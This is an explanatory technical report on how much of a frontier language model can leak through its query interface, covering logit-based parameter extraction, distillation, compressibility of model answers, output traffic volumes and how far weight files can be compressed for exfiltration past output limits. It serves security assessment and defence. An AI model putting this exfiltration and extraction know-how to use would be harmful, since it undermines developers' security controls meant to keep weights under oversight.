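# How much of a frontier AI model leaks through its query interface

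## What can leak, to whom, and how it is measured

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its behaviour comes from its weights, or parameters, which are up to trillions of numbers that the developer sets by training the model on very large amounts of text. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report from the American policy research organisation RAND, says the weights "encode the core intelligence of an AI". Companies with the most capable models, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, generally keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through a query interface, or API, which takes a customer's text and returns an answer.

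The training budget pays for the weights, so frontier AI companies have good reason to ask how much of a model its answers reveal. That depends on who collects the answers and on what "the model" means. Both points require some background on how a model produces an answer.

### From a prompt to a word

OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a guide for programmers, includes a small example in which GPT-4o mini has to classify the newspaper headline "Tennis Champion Showcases Hidden Talents in Symphony Orchestra Debut" as Technology, Politics, Sports or Art. The model answers "Art".

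Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, the units of text that the model processes. A common word is often a single token, while rarer words are split into several. In Cook's *The difference between tokens and words* (2025), "trumpet" is one token and "flugelhorn" is four. In English, a token is roughly four characters, or three-quarters of a word, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. A model's vocabulary is the set of all tokens it uses. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens for both models, whose weights anyone may download.

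The model turns the tokens into lists of values and passes these through many layers of arithmetic with the weights. At the end stands the internal state, one list of values from which the next token will follow. The length of that list is the hidden dimension, or width, of the model, and in the gpt-oss models it is 2,880. The final layer is a matrix that turns the internal state into one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, write the whole process in one line:

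*f*(*p*) = softmax(**W** · *g*(*p*))

Here *p* is the prompt, *g*(*p*) is the internal state, and **W** is the final layer. Softmax converts logits into probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results, so the probabilities add up to one.

In the headline example, the model gave "Art" a probability of 97.23% and "Sports" 1.39%. The interface reports these as log-probabilities, the natural logarithms of the probabilities, which are −0.028 and −4.278. A log-probability of zero would mean certainty. The two values differ by 4.25, and so do the two tokens' logits, because softmax in effect subtracts the same amount from every logit. Since *e* to the power of 4.25 is about 70, "Art" was about 70 times as likely as "Sports". The absolute level of the logits cannot be recovered from the log-probabilities, because adding 10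 to every logit would leave all the probabilities unchanged.

The server then samples a token, picking one at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and another, top_p, limits it to the most likely tokens. The server adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the computation for the next one, until the model produces a token that marks the end. Longer answers take more rounds, about 670 for a page of 500 words.

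The provider always returns text and decides how much of the rest a customer sees. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its current interfaces, lists log-probabilities for up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, up from five in the 2023 guide. It also lists logit bias, which lets the customer add a number between −100 and 100 to the logits of chosen tokens before sampling. Support for these options varies by model. Twenty is a small fraction of some 200,000 scores, but unlike plain text, these scores are measurements from inside the model. Many models also write a reasoning trace, intermediate text that comes before the answer. OpenAI bills customers for those tokens but doesn't show them as answer text.

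### The customer and the intruder

The customer has an account, sends prompts and keeps the answers. Carlini and colleagues assume that the customer learns only what follows from the prompt and the answer, and gains nothing from timing the server, for example. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) assumes the customer has even less access, seeing only text and no token probabilities, but can use any public information about the model family.

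A customer can try to calculate some of a model's actual parameter values from its answers, which is called exact extraction, or train a new model on those answers. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual form of the second method, in which the customer collects many pairs of prompts and answers, then adjusts the new model until its answers to those prompts differ as little as possible from the collected ones. This is distillation, with the original model as teacher and the new one as student. Developers routinely use it to make small models out of their own large ones. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused Chinese companies of abusing distillation but stressed that the technique itself is legitimate, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model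 Distillation Attacks*.

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes an intruder who has already broken into the server and can read the unencrypted weights, but still has to get them out. The intruder has no physical access, so cannot carry the file away on a USB stick, and the provider inspects outgoing traffic. The data therefore has to be hidden inside what look like ordinary answers, sent to accounts that the intruder controls. These answers serve only to carry the data, and the paper states explicitly that the intruder is not distilling anything. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) makes the same distinction, and counts taking the stored model file as direct theft, not as extraction through queries.

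A protection against one adversary may do almost nothing against the other. Withholding log-probabilities deprives the customer of information, but the intruder can read the weights and doesn't need it. An output limit, which caps how much data may leave the servers, mainly hinders the intruder. The largest budget that Liu and colleagues test is ten thousand queries, and ten thousand answers of 500 words come to under 30 megabytes of text. A weight file is thousands of times bigger, so a cap that makes stealing it very slow could still let all those answers through.

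### The weight file, the parameter values and the behaviour

Three things can leak, and each has its own unit.

A weight file's size in bytes means little without the number of bits used per parameter. The size is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) uses 32 bits per parameter, which would make gpt-oss-120b, with its 116.8 billion parameters, a 467-gigabyte file. At the common 16 bits, it would be 234 gigabytes. OpenAI stored most of the weights at 4.25 bits, and the published file is 60.8 GiB, or about 65 gigabytes. Relative to the 32-bit version, that is a compression ratio (original size divided by compressed size) of roughly seven.

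Leakage of exact parameter values is measured as a share of all parameters. For example, the final layer of gpt-oss-120b, whose weights are public, holds 201,088 times 2,880 values, about 0.58 billion, or 0.5% of the model. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) explains why, for a common kind of network, even a perfect extraction may not recover the original values. Doubling all the numbers that feed into one neuron and halving those that carry its output onward leaves the network's behavior unchanged, as does reordering the neurons. An attacker can't tell from answers alone which of these equivalent versions is on the server, but any of them works equally well for someone who wants to run the copy.

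Test scores measure how much of a model's behaviour has leaked. For distillation, the most convenient figure is the share of the gap closed, which is the student's gain on a test divided by the teacher's lead over the student before training. If the teacher scores 80 and training raises the student from 50 to 65, the student has closed half the gap.

The three can't be added into one estimate of how much of the model has leaked, as the two gpt-oss models show. Their sizes and scores come from OpenAI's model card, with the scores taken at the highest reasoning setting. The final-layer figures follow from each model's vocabulary size and width.

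| | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Weight file | 60.8 GiB | 12.8 GiB |
| All parameters | 116.8 billion | 20.9 billion |
| Final layer | 0.58 billion (0.5%) | 0.58 billion (2.8%) |
| AIME 2025, competition mathematics, with tools | 97.9% | 98.7% |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 90.0% | 85.3% |
| HealthBench, medical conversations | 57.6 | 42.5 |

The smaller model's file is about a fifth the size of the larger one's, but their final layers are the same size. The smaller model scores slightly higher in mathematics and a quarter lower on medical conversations. These measures cannot be converted into one another. Someone who has only the final layer of gpt-oss-120b has half a percent of its parameters and cannot use them to answer any questions. Half a weight file does not provide half the model's capability either, and Brown and colleagues assume that a partial theft is worth far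 less than a complete one.

The file, the parameters and the behaviour also overlap. Anyone who has the complete file has every parameter and all of the behaviour, so adding the three together would count one loss three times. But a student model may match many of the teacher's scores without holding a single byte of its file. The claim that "ten percent of the model has leaked" is therefore meaningless unless we know whether it refers to the file, the parameters or the behaviour.

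### Accuracy and fidelity

A copy's behaviour can be measured by its accuracy or its fidelity, a distinction central to the work of Jagielski and colleagues. Accuracy is how often the copy gets the task right, and fidelity is how often it gives the same answer as the original, right or wrong.

Take ten true-or-false questions, and suppose the original misses numbers 3 and 7. A copy that misses the same two has an accuracy of 80% and a fidelity of 100%. A copy that misses numbers 1 and 2 instead is just as accurate, but it agrees with the original on only six questions out of ten. And a copy that gets everything right beats the original on accuracy while its fidelity is 80%. Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026), in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, give the formula, in which *s* is the copy, *t* the original and *X* a chosen set of test inputs:

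fidelity(*s*) = (number of inputs *x* in *X* for which *s*(*x*) = *t*(*x*)) / (number of inputs in *X*)

Whether accuracy or fidelity matters more depends on what the copy is for. Jagielski and Papernot (2020) observe in *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?'* that a thief who wants to stop paying for the interface wants accuracy, and would welcome a copy that corrects the original's mistakes. Someone preparing a further attack on the original wants the copy to reproduce those mistakes, since a weakness found in a faithful copy is more likely to exist in the original too. The strictest form of fidelity is functional equivalence, where the copy and the original agree on every possible input. Carlini and colleagues use "fidelity" in this strict sense, so it is worth checking whether a published figure refers to a test set or to all inputs.

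High fidelity on a test set does not show that a copy matches the original on other inputs. Baltz and colleagues point out that many different copies fit the collected answers about equally well but differ on inputs nobody queried, and two copies with the same average agreement with the original can still decide differently about the same person. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy attacks, therefore favors studies that also test agreement on inputs drawn evenly from the whole range of possible ones. This is feasible for a small classifier, but it is hard to say what an even sample of all possible prompts to a language model would be. With random sampling, a language model may also word its answer differently each time it receives the same prompt, so requiring identical wording is too strict a test. The researcher has to choose a measure of similarity instead, and that choice affects the result.

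The copy does not need to share any parameters with the original, because different computations can produce the same answers. The formulas 2(*x* + 3) and 2*x* + 6 give the same result for every *x*, though one contains a 3 and the other a 6. A person who sees only the results cannot tell which formula produced them, and for most purposes does not need to. Large networks can produce the same answers in vastly more ways. The student starts with its own weights, often in a smaller network with fewer layers, and training adjusts them until it gives similar answers. Even the provider could not reproduce its model's exact weights by training it again. Jagielski and Papernot ran the same training program twice and got two different models, because random starting values, the random grouping of the training data and small irregularities in the chips' arithmetic all affect the result.

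### What an assessor has to find out

The risk of weight theft depends on how long an intruder would need to move a usable weight file out through the model's answers, and whether the provider would notice first. Assessing it requires estimates of how small the file can be made and how much hidden data the answers can carry.

For exact extraction, the assessor has to establish which parameters the returned numbers determine, what share of the model those parameters make up, and what someone could do with them. The finding applies only to the interface as it was when tested, and may change as soon as the provider removes an option such as logit bias.

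A measure of distillation should show how much of the gap with the teacher a student closes for a given number of queries, on the tasks that matter. It should also show how far the same developer would have got without the teacher, which is easy to leave out. If a student gains ten points from the teacher's answers, and would have gained eight from freely available training data, access to the teacher added two points.

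## Measuring how much information the answers carry

Stolen weights would have to leave the servers among ordinary answers, so estimating the theft starts with measuring how much data those answers carry. Information is measured in bits, and one bit is the information in a single yes-or-no choice. Ten bits can distinguish 2^10, or 1,024, possibilities, and picking one item out of *N* takes log2(*N*) bits.

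A token from a vocabulary of 200,000 can carry at most log2(200,000), or about 17.6 bits. For a vocabulary of 32,000, the maximum is 15.0 bits. Text would reach the maximum only if every token in the vocabulary were equally likely at every position, which would produce a random string of word fragments. Answers that have to pass for ordinary text carry much less. But a provider that only counts tokens has to assume the maximum, because an intruder who controls the server could send a random string.

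### From predictions to bits

Ordinary text carries less because much of it is predictable. After "the capital of France is", "Paris" adds almost no information. A token that a model gave probability *p* carries −log2(*p*) bits. In the headline example, the answer "Art", at 97.23%, carries 0.04 bits, and "Sports", at 1.39%, would have carried 6.2 bits. Dividing a log-probability from the interface by −0.693 converts it to bits.

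Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated the information in English in 1951 by having people guess the next letter of a text. Language models can be used to make the same kind of estimate over much longer passages. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) ran four models on web pages and used one of them to compare genres. The number of bits per character kept falling as the models saw more of the preceding text, up to about 10,000 characters, so the end of a long document carries less information per token than its beginning. Poems carried considerably more information than web pages or Wikipedia articles. *LLMZip* (2023) measured 0.709 bits per character for a megabyte of Wikipedia text, using Meta's LLaMA-7B as the predictor. At four to five characters per token, that is about three bits per token, roughly a sixth of the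 ceiling.

Chatbots write even more predictably. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) measures this with a branching factor, the number of equally likely tokens that would leave the same uncertainty about what comes next. The training that turns a raw language model into an assistant typically cuts this number by a factor of two to five. At the start of an answer, it can fall from 12 to 1.2, or from 3.6 to 0.3 bits per token (bits are the base-2 logarithm of the branching factor).

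Arithmetic coding uses such predictions to compress text. Suppose the model gives the three tokens of a message probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The coder takes the range of numbers from 0 to 1 and divides it among all possible first tokens in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the actual token's share, here half the range, divides that among the possible second tokens, and does the same for the third. The remaining range is 1/64 wide. Any number inside it identifies the message, and writing one down takes about six binary digits, the sum of the tokens' one, two and three bits. The receiver runs the same model, checks which token's share contains the number, adds that token to the text and repeats.

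The measured size therefore depends on the predictor as well as the text. If *P* is the process that produced the text and *Q* is the model that predicts it, the average cost per token is

H(*P*) + KL(*P* ‖ *Q*)

The entropy, H(*P*), measures how unpredictable the text itself is. The other term, which is never negative, is the penalty for errors in *Q*'s probabilities. The compressed size is therefore an upper limit on the information in the text, and a better predictor may lower that limit. The compressed size also doesn't include the model, which the sender and receiver must both already have.

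The sender and receiver must also compute the same probabilities. *High-Throughput LLM-Based Compression and What It Takes* (2026) lists what has to be identical on both sides, including the model, the tokenizer and the coder's settings. Getting identical probabilities is difficult because different chips, or different groupings of requests on the same chip, round numbers slightly differently. One discrepancy can make the receiver decode a wrong token, and every later prediction is then based on the wrong text.

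### Compressing chatbot answers

The most direct measurements of model-written text come from *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026), published in April by researchers at Harvard, Cambridge and Anthropic. They sorted a public collection of a million real conversations with language models into 50 topics and used ten of them. Their predictor was Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small model with public weights. They report the compressed size as a fraction of the original, counting the original at 15.0 bits per token, the maximum for Mistral's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

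Mistral alone compressed messages of at least 200 tokens to 0.18 of their original size, or 2.7 bits per token. The researchers then trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, for each topic. With the right adapter, the ratio fell to 0.09. In practice, software has to choose the adapter. When it used the whole text to choose, the average was 1.37 bits per token. When it saw only the user's prompt, it picked the right topic 55% of the time, but the ratio was still 0.10 because even an adapter for the wrong topic helps.

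Compression varied widely by topic. With the right adapter, role-play compressed to 0.05 and general chat to 0.11. The unadapted model did worst on technical text and code, at 0.28, but the right adapter reduced this to 0.10. This is consistent with *LLM-based Source Code Compression via Thresholded Symbol Ranking* (Nardone and Ferragina, 2026), which tested 30 models on program files and found that those specialised in code compressed them best. The paper also found that language models compress source code more than natural language, which matters for a provider whose customers mostly write software.

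Chatbot text and Wikipedia compress almost equally well without adapters, with ratios of 0.18 and 0.176, while with adapters the ratios are 0.09 and 0.148. Rinberg and colleagues suggest in an appendix that chatbot text is about twice as compressible as Wikipedia, but they compare the adapted ratio for chat with the unadapted one for Wikipedia. Most of the apparent advantage of chatbot text therefore comes from the adapters, and a provider that wants elevenfold compression would have to keep training them on its own traffic. The conversations are from 2023 or earlier, and the output of current models working as agents may compress differently.

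This compression requires a model to process every token twice, once to compress and once to decompress. Nardone and Ferragina found that larger models compress better but are proportionally slower. Protecting against rounding differences also takes space. Rinberg and colleagues tried a scheme that sends extra bits to keep the compressor and decompressor synchronized, and it needed 0.75 bits per token on a set of transcripts whose theoretical minimum was 0.45.

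The methods so far give the receiver the exact text. If a shorter answer will do, the provider can save more by having the model rewrite its answer before compression. The researchers had Opus, the largest model in Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family from 2025, solve 90 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and then restate each solution as briefly as possible. The original solutions compressed to a ratio of 0.073 and the rewritten ones to 0.039. Keeping the most compressible of ten rewrites lowered the ratio to 0.034, which is nearly thirtyfold compression.

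Rewriting shortens the text more than it reduces the bits needed to encode it. In a similar test with Haiku, the smallest Claude 4.5 model, a typical solution shrank from 2,100 characters to 590, but the total number of bits fell by only about half. The rewriting had removed stock phrases such as "Step 1:" and "Therefore", which took almost no bits to encode, so the remaining characters averaged nearly twice as many bits each. The researchers checked whether correct answers survived, but not whether people found the terse versions as clear or as useful for learning.

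### Ten yes/no answers

The paper's most striking numbers come from a protocol modelled on Twenty Questions. A small model outside the protected servers drafts an answer to the user's problem and writes ten yes/no questions about its draft, such as whether a particular step is correct. A large model inside the servers answers each question, and the small model revises its draft. The protected side can run an identical copy of the small model to generate the same questions, so only the ten replies have to cross the boundary, at one bit each.

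Rinberg and colleagues report that when Haiku asks the questions and Opus answers them, the ten bits let Haiku solve 23% to 72% of the problems that Opus had solved and Haiku had not on easier tests, and 7% to 38% on harder ones. As a control, they also had Haiku answer its own questions, which takes no information from Opus.

| Test | Problems | Recovered, Haiku replying | Recovered, Opus replying |
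|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school arithmetic | 110 | 19.1% | 23.3% |
| MATH, algebra | 85 | 28.6% | 27.5% |
| MATH, geometry | 51 | 28.1% | 37.3% |
| MATH, number theory | 12 | 66.7% | 72.2% |
| GPQA, science, multiple choice | 15 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| MBPP, short Python programs | 44 | 36.4% | 37.9% |
| AIME, competition mathematics | 34 | 10.8% | 6.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions | 206 | 6.5% | 7.9% |

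Most of the improvement came from Haiku checking its own work. Opus's replies added nine points in geometry and at most six elsewhere. Haiku did slightly better without them on AIME and in algebra. In 31% of the recovered problems, Opus had answered yes to every question. The 72% at the top of the reported range comes from only twelve problems.

The setting also favored the protocol, because Opus could see the correct answer when it replied. In a more realistic version, Opus had to rely on its own solution, and the recovery rate fell on all eight tests. The unweighted mean dropped from 26.6% to 22.0%, while Haiku replying to itself reached 21.9%, so there is almost no evidence that Opus's ten bits helped in this version. The missing answer key may not account for the whole drop, because this version also let a judge end the exchange early.

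The recovery rate also makes the results look better than the share of the gap closed does, because it ignores problems that Haiku first got right and then got wrong. In a separate check on problems that every model had solved, 11.3% of the geometry answers were wrong after the exchange, compared with 0.7% of the Python programs.

The transcripts show two typical failures. Haiku may ask about every step of a solution whose starting point is wrong, and get a truthful yes each time. It may also be too confused to ask anything useful. On some programming tasks, it asked about type hints and error handling when the bug was elsewhere. Asking a hundred questions brought only small and inconsistent gains. When Opus also wrote the questions, recovery rose from 37.9% to 51.5% on the Python tasks and from 7.9% to 13.1% on Humanity's Last Exam, so poor questions seem to be part of the problem. Some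 knowledge also doesn't fit the yes/no format. For example, a model that cannot compute the square root of 17 is unlikely to get its decimals from ten replies.

Every answer in the AIME competition is a whole number from 0 to 999, so ten bits are enough to write any of them. A protocol that uses ten bits to recover 7% of the problems is therefore far from efficient. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a post by one of the paper's authors, says the scheme is not ready for production. For now, an assessor should count on lossless compression, and on rewriting where customers accept it.

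### One answer in different units

The average Opus answer to an AIME problem was 1,083 tokens long. Its size depends heavily on how one counts.

| Form of the answer | Bits per token | Total bits |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text, 4 bytes per token | 32 | 34,700 |
| Ceiling for a vocabulary of 200,000 | 17.6 | 19,100 |
| Token numbers, 2 bytes each | 16 | 17,300 |
| Compressed with a general model | 2.7 | 2,900 |
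| Compressed with adapters | 1.37 | 1,500 |
| Rewritten, then compressed | – | 700 |
| Ten yes/no replies | – | 10 |

The compressed sizes are approximate. The two per-token values come from chat messages, and AIME solutions compress somewhat better. Mistral also cuts text into shorter tokens than a model with a larger vocabulary, so its bits per token don't apply exactly to such a model. The last row is a message that usually fails to replace the answer, so its size isn't comparable to those in the lossless rows.

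The difference between two and four bytes per token causes the most trouble in practice. A server can store a token as its number in the vocabulary, and most traffic estimates allow two bytes for it. Two bytes can number only 65,536 tokens, so a vocabulary of 200,000 needs slightly more, 18 bits. Customers, however, normally receive plain text, in which an English token takes about four bytes. Compressing the answers to 1.37 bits per token is therefore twelvefold compression relative to two-byte token numbers but 23-fold relative to plain text, even though the compressed data is the same. The choice of baseline also affects the results for the compression program gzip. Its usual ratio on text is about 0.33, but its ratio on chat messages is 0.77 in the token-based measure of Rinberg and colleagues.

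Combining a compression ratio from one source with a traffic estimate from another can easily give a result that is off by a factor of two if the two use different original sizes.

### How much text leaves in a day

In February 2024, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said ChatGPT produced about 100 billion words a day. That is about 133 billion tokens, which take up about 270 GB as token numbers and over 500 GB as plain text. The figure of 200 GB a day often quoted alongside his estimate is too low because it allows only two bytes per word.

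*Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* guesses that OpenAI sends out 1 TB of text a day in 2026. The estimate starts from OpenRouter, a marketplace that forwards developers' requests to hundreds of models and handled about a trillion tokens a day in November 2025. The post assumes that each token takes two bytes, that half the tokens are output, and that OpenAI produces four times as much as OpenRouter. However, it makes an arithmetic error. A trillion tokens at two bytes each make 2 TB, not 500 GB as the post states, so its assumptions lead to 4 TB a day.

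The factor of four also looks low. Aubakirova and Midha's study of OpenRouter's traffic, *state of ai* (2025), puts OpenAI's API alone at 8.6 trillion tokens a day. In 2026 OpenAI told investors that its APIs were processing more than 15 billion tokens a minute, or about 22 trillion a day. At two bytes per token, the output would come to about 4 TB a day if a tenth of those tokens were output, or 22 TB if half were. ChatGPT's output would add to this.

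A commenter on the post estimated 1 to 10 TB per data centre per day from the roughly one quadrillion tokens a month that Google was processing in July 2025. The commenter assumed that a tenth were output, spread them over ten data centres, and allowed for sixteenfold growth in eight months. Growth was much slower. Google's *I/O 2026* (2026) reports more than 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month for May 2026, about three times the figure ten months earlier. With the commenter's other assumptions, that comes to 21 TB a day, or 2 TB for each of ten data centres, which is still within the estimated range.

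Google's own products account for most of the tokens it processes. Its APIs, which serve outside developers, processed 19 billion tokens a minute in May, about a quarter of the total. By October the figure was nearly 32 billion a minute (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*), or about 46 trillion a day.

All these official counts lump together the tokens that customers send in and the tokens that models send back. Input usually dominates, since a request may include long documents and the whole conversation so far. The commenter's share of a tenth comes from OpenRouter's data. The post's half is, in its author's own view, probably too high. The author also asked about 20 colleagues in AI safety about their use of APIs and coding agents, and their incoming data was roughly a twentieth of what they sent. For Google's APIs in October, the choice of share matters as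 much as the compression:

| Share that is output | Output tokens per day | At 2 bytes | As plain text | At 1.37 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.3 trillion | 4.6 TB | 9 TB | 0.4 TB |
| 10% | 4.6 trillion | 9 TB | 18 TB | 0.8 TB |
| 50% | 23 trillion | 46 TB | 92 TB | 3.9 TB |

Even the output share may overstate what leaves the servers, because hidden reasoning traces can count as output although no customer receives them. But the table treats every token as text, and images, audio and video take far more bytes. A provider's total also covers many models in many places, while an intruder has access to particular servers. To set an output limit, the provider needs the traffic of each group of servers that holds a copy of the weights. It can measure that traffic directly, while outsiders can only guess.

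## Measuring how small the weights can be made

The traffic estimates are only useful alongside the size of the weight file. That size depends on the number of parameters, the bits used for each, and how much quality a thief would give up for a smaller file.

### How large frontier models are

Companies that release a model's weights also disclose its parameter count. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Kimi's announcement of July 2026. Moonshot claimed that the model was then the world's largest open-weight system, as Reuters reports in *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* (2026). The August version of DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.65 trillion parameters, according to NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* (2026). In October the French company Mistral released a model with one trillion, according to Stanciuc's *Mistral releases open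 weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026).

K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are mixtures of experts, networks that use only a few of their many parts for each token. DeepSeek's model uses 49 billion parameters per token, or 3% of the total. A thief still needs the other 97%, because different tokens use different parts.

Elon Musk has given some parameter counts for the closed models of his company xAI. Grok 4.5 builds on a model with 1.5 trillion parameters, according to Free Press Journal's *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla*. In April 2026 Musk said that models with 6 and 10 trillion parameters were in training. 新智元's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026) describes 6 trillion as double the size of Grok 3 and Grok 4, which would give those two about 3 trillion each, twice as many as the newer Grok 4.5.

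Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes the size of its model weights only as "multi-terabyte". The phrase appears in a list of security controls, which includes limits on outgoing data that make stealing the weights slower and easier to detect. Two terabytes would hold from one trillion parameters at 16 bits each to four trillion at 4 bits.

Outsiders have tried to infer the sizes of closed models from how well the models recall facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) fits a curve to the factual recall scores of 93 open-weight models and uses it to estimate the sizes of closed ones, including 5.3 trillion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6 and 9.7 trillion for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The 90% prediction band extends by a factor of about 3.2 in either direction, which gives a range of 3 to 31 trillion for GPT-5.5. The method also underestimates the sizes of models that often refuse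 to answer. *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, a critique of the paper, proposes changes to the questions and the scoring.

The method put Grok 3 and Grok 4 at no more than 2.2 trillion parameters, below the 3 trillion that Musk's figures imply. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) instead estimates size from models' recall of well-known texts, and presents its results as lower bounds. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* put GPT-4o at about 200 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at about 400 billion, but these older estimates are a poor guide to current models.

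For the largest models of late 2026, one to ten trillion parameters is a reasonable working range.

### From parameters to bytes

Each bit per parameter adds 125 GB to the file of a trillion-parameter model.

| Bits per parameter | 1 trillion parameters | 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3) | 10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 TB | 5.6 TB | 20 TB |
| 8 | 1 TB | 2.8 TB | 10 TB |
| 4 | 0.5 TB | 1.4 TB | 5 TB |
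| 1.15 | 144 GB | 403 GB | 1.4 TB |
| 0.1 | 12.5 GB | 35 GB | 125 GB |

Companies run models at 16, 8 and 4 bits per weight. The two smallest sizes come from research on weight theft, and the evidence for the last one is thin. The largest size in each column is 160 times the smallest, so uncertainty about compression matters more than the tenfold uncertainty about parameter counts.

The published weights of the largest open models are already near the 4-bit row. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* reports that K3 stores 4 bits per weight in groups of 32. In this format, each group also has an 8-bit scaling factor, which brings the total to 4.25 bits per weight. If all of K3's weights used this format, the file would be about 1.49 TB. DeepSeek's model card lists 4 bits per weight for the experts, which make up most of such a model, and 8 bits for most of the other weights.

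### Lossless compression

Lossless compression restores every weight exactly. It works because some values are much more common than others. In bfloat16, the usual 16-bit format, eight bits record a weight's order of magnitude. Most weights in a layer have similar magnitudes, so those eight bits are largely predictable.

Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Shannon Bound with Lossless LLM Weight Compression*, measured this redundancy in six open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. For each layer, they counted how often every stored value occurred and calculated the entropy,

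*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log2(*pᵢ*)

where *pᵢ* is the share of weights that have the value *i*. If a layer used four values equally often, it would need 2 bits per weight. If one of the four made up 97% of the weights and the others 1% each, 0.24 bits would be enough.

In bfloat16, the models needed 11 to 12 of their 16 bits, so lossless compression can shrink the file by a factor of at most about 1.5. A trillion parameters would still take up about 1.4 TB. Files in two widely used formats that round weights in groups, with a separate scaling factor for each group, could shrink by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.3. K3's format also works in groups. If it compresses similarly, lossless compression would reduce the 1.49 TB to between 1.1 and 1.4 TB.

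The reduction of up to tenfold cited in the paper's abstract comes from plain 4-bit formats without group scaling, where the files were six to ten times larger than their entropy required. These files hold only 0.4 to 0.7 bits of information per weight, which is possible only if, on average, more than 60% of the weights in a layer have the same value. The rounding had therefore already erased most of the differences between weights, and lossless compression preserves only the rounded weights.

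Tan and colleagues built a coder that comes within 0.01 to 0.1 bits of the entropy, so better coding of individual weights would save little more. A coder that found patterns across weights could in principle go lower, just as a better predictor compresses text further.

Providers also benefit from compressing weights, because it frees memory on the chips. In the paper's tests, compression let a 14-billion-parameter model handle 75 requests at once instead of 47. An intruder who finds weights that are already compressed can't shrink them by the same amount again.

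### Rounding the weights

Larger savings require changing the weights. Rounding, or quantization, replaces each weight with the nearest of a few allowed values, at most 256 with 8 bits per weight and 16 with 4 bits. Suppose a group contains the weights 0.82, −0.31, 0.05 and −0.64. With a scaling factor of 0.12, the file stores the whole numbers 7, −3, 0 and −5, and the model calculates with 0.84, −0.36, 0 and −0.60. Each weight is slightly off, but a layer multiplies the weights by its inputs and adds up thousands of the products, so the errors partly cancel out.

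Brown and colleagues report that providers commonly serve models at half or even a quarter of their 16-bit size, and that earlier research compressed models up to fourfold while keeping high fidelity. Some developers now prepare models for this compression during training. According to NVIDIA's description of K3, Moonshot trained it with 4-bit weights from the fine-tuning stage onward so the network could adapt to the rounding. NVIDIA (2026) offers another 4-bit model, a version of DeepSeek V4 Pro that it describes as ready for commercial use.

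Compressing a model below 4 bits per parameter noticeably reduces its quality, at least in small models. Brown and colleagues tested AQLM, a leading method for compressing models that must still run efficiently, on Alibaba's Qwen2-7B. The uncompressed model scored 70.5 on the general-knowledge test MMLU, where guessing scores about 25. With AQLM it scored 65.6 at 3.01 bits per parameter, 60.3 at 2.26 bits and 34.0 at 1.52 bits. The smaller Qwen2-1.5B lost six points at 2.03 bits and scored no better than guessing at 1.15 bits.

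Knowledge tests may miss damage to other abilities. Tan and colleagues cite several studies in which lossy compression made models less reliable on tasks that need a lot of reasoning.

### How much further a thief could go

A provider needs compressed weights that work quickly for every request, but a thief has to restore the weights only once and can use much more computing power to do it. Brown and colleagues therefore compressed the two Qwen2 models more aggressively than a provider would, then retrained them to repair some of the damage.

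| Model | Bits per parameter | Compression from 16 bits | MMLU after retraining | MMLU with AQLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | – | 56.5 | – |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 7.9-fold | 55.5 | 50.7 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 13.9-fold | 54.9 | 23.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 27.6-fold | 48.4 | 24.1 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | – | 70.5 | – |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 5.3-fold | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 7.1-fold | 61.2 | 60.3 |
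| Qwen2-7B | 1.52 | 10.5-fold | 48.5 | 34.0 |

(In the paper's own table, "low compression" refers to the fewest bits, so the labels read the wrong way round.)

The smaller model is more worrying because it lost only 1.6 points at 1.15 bits per parameter. The retraining used a billion tokens, about 0.014% of the 7 trillion used to train the model originally. A network with random weights still scored at chance after the same retraining, so the knowledge can't have come from the retraining alone.

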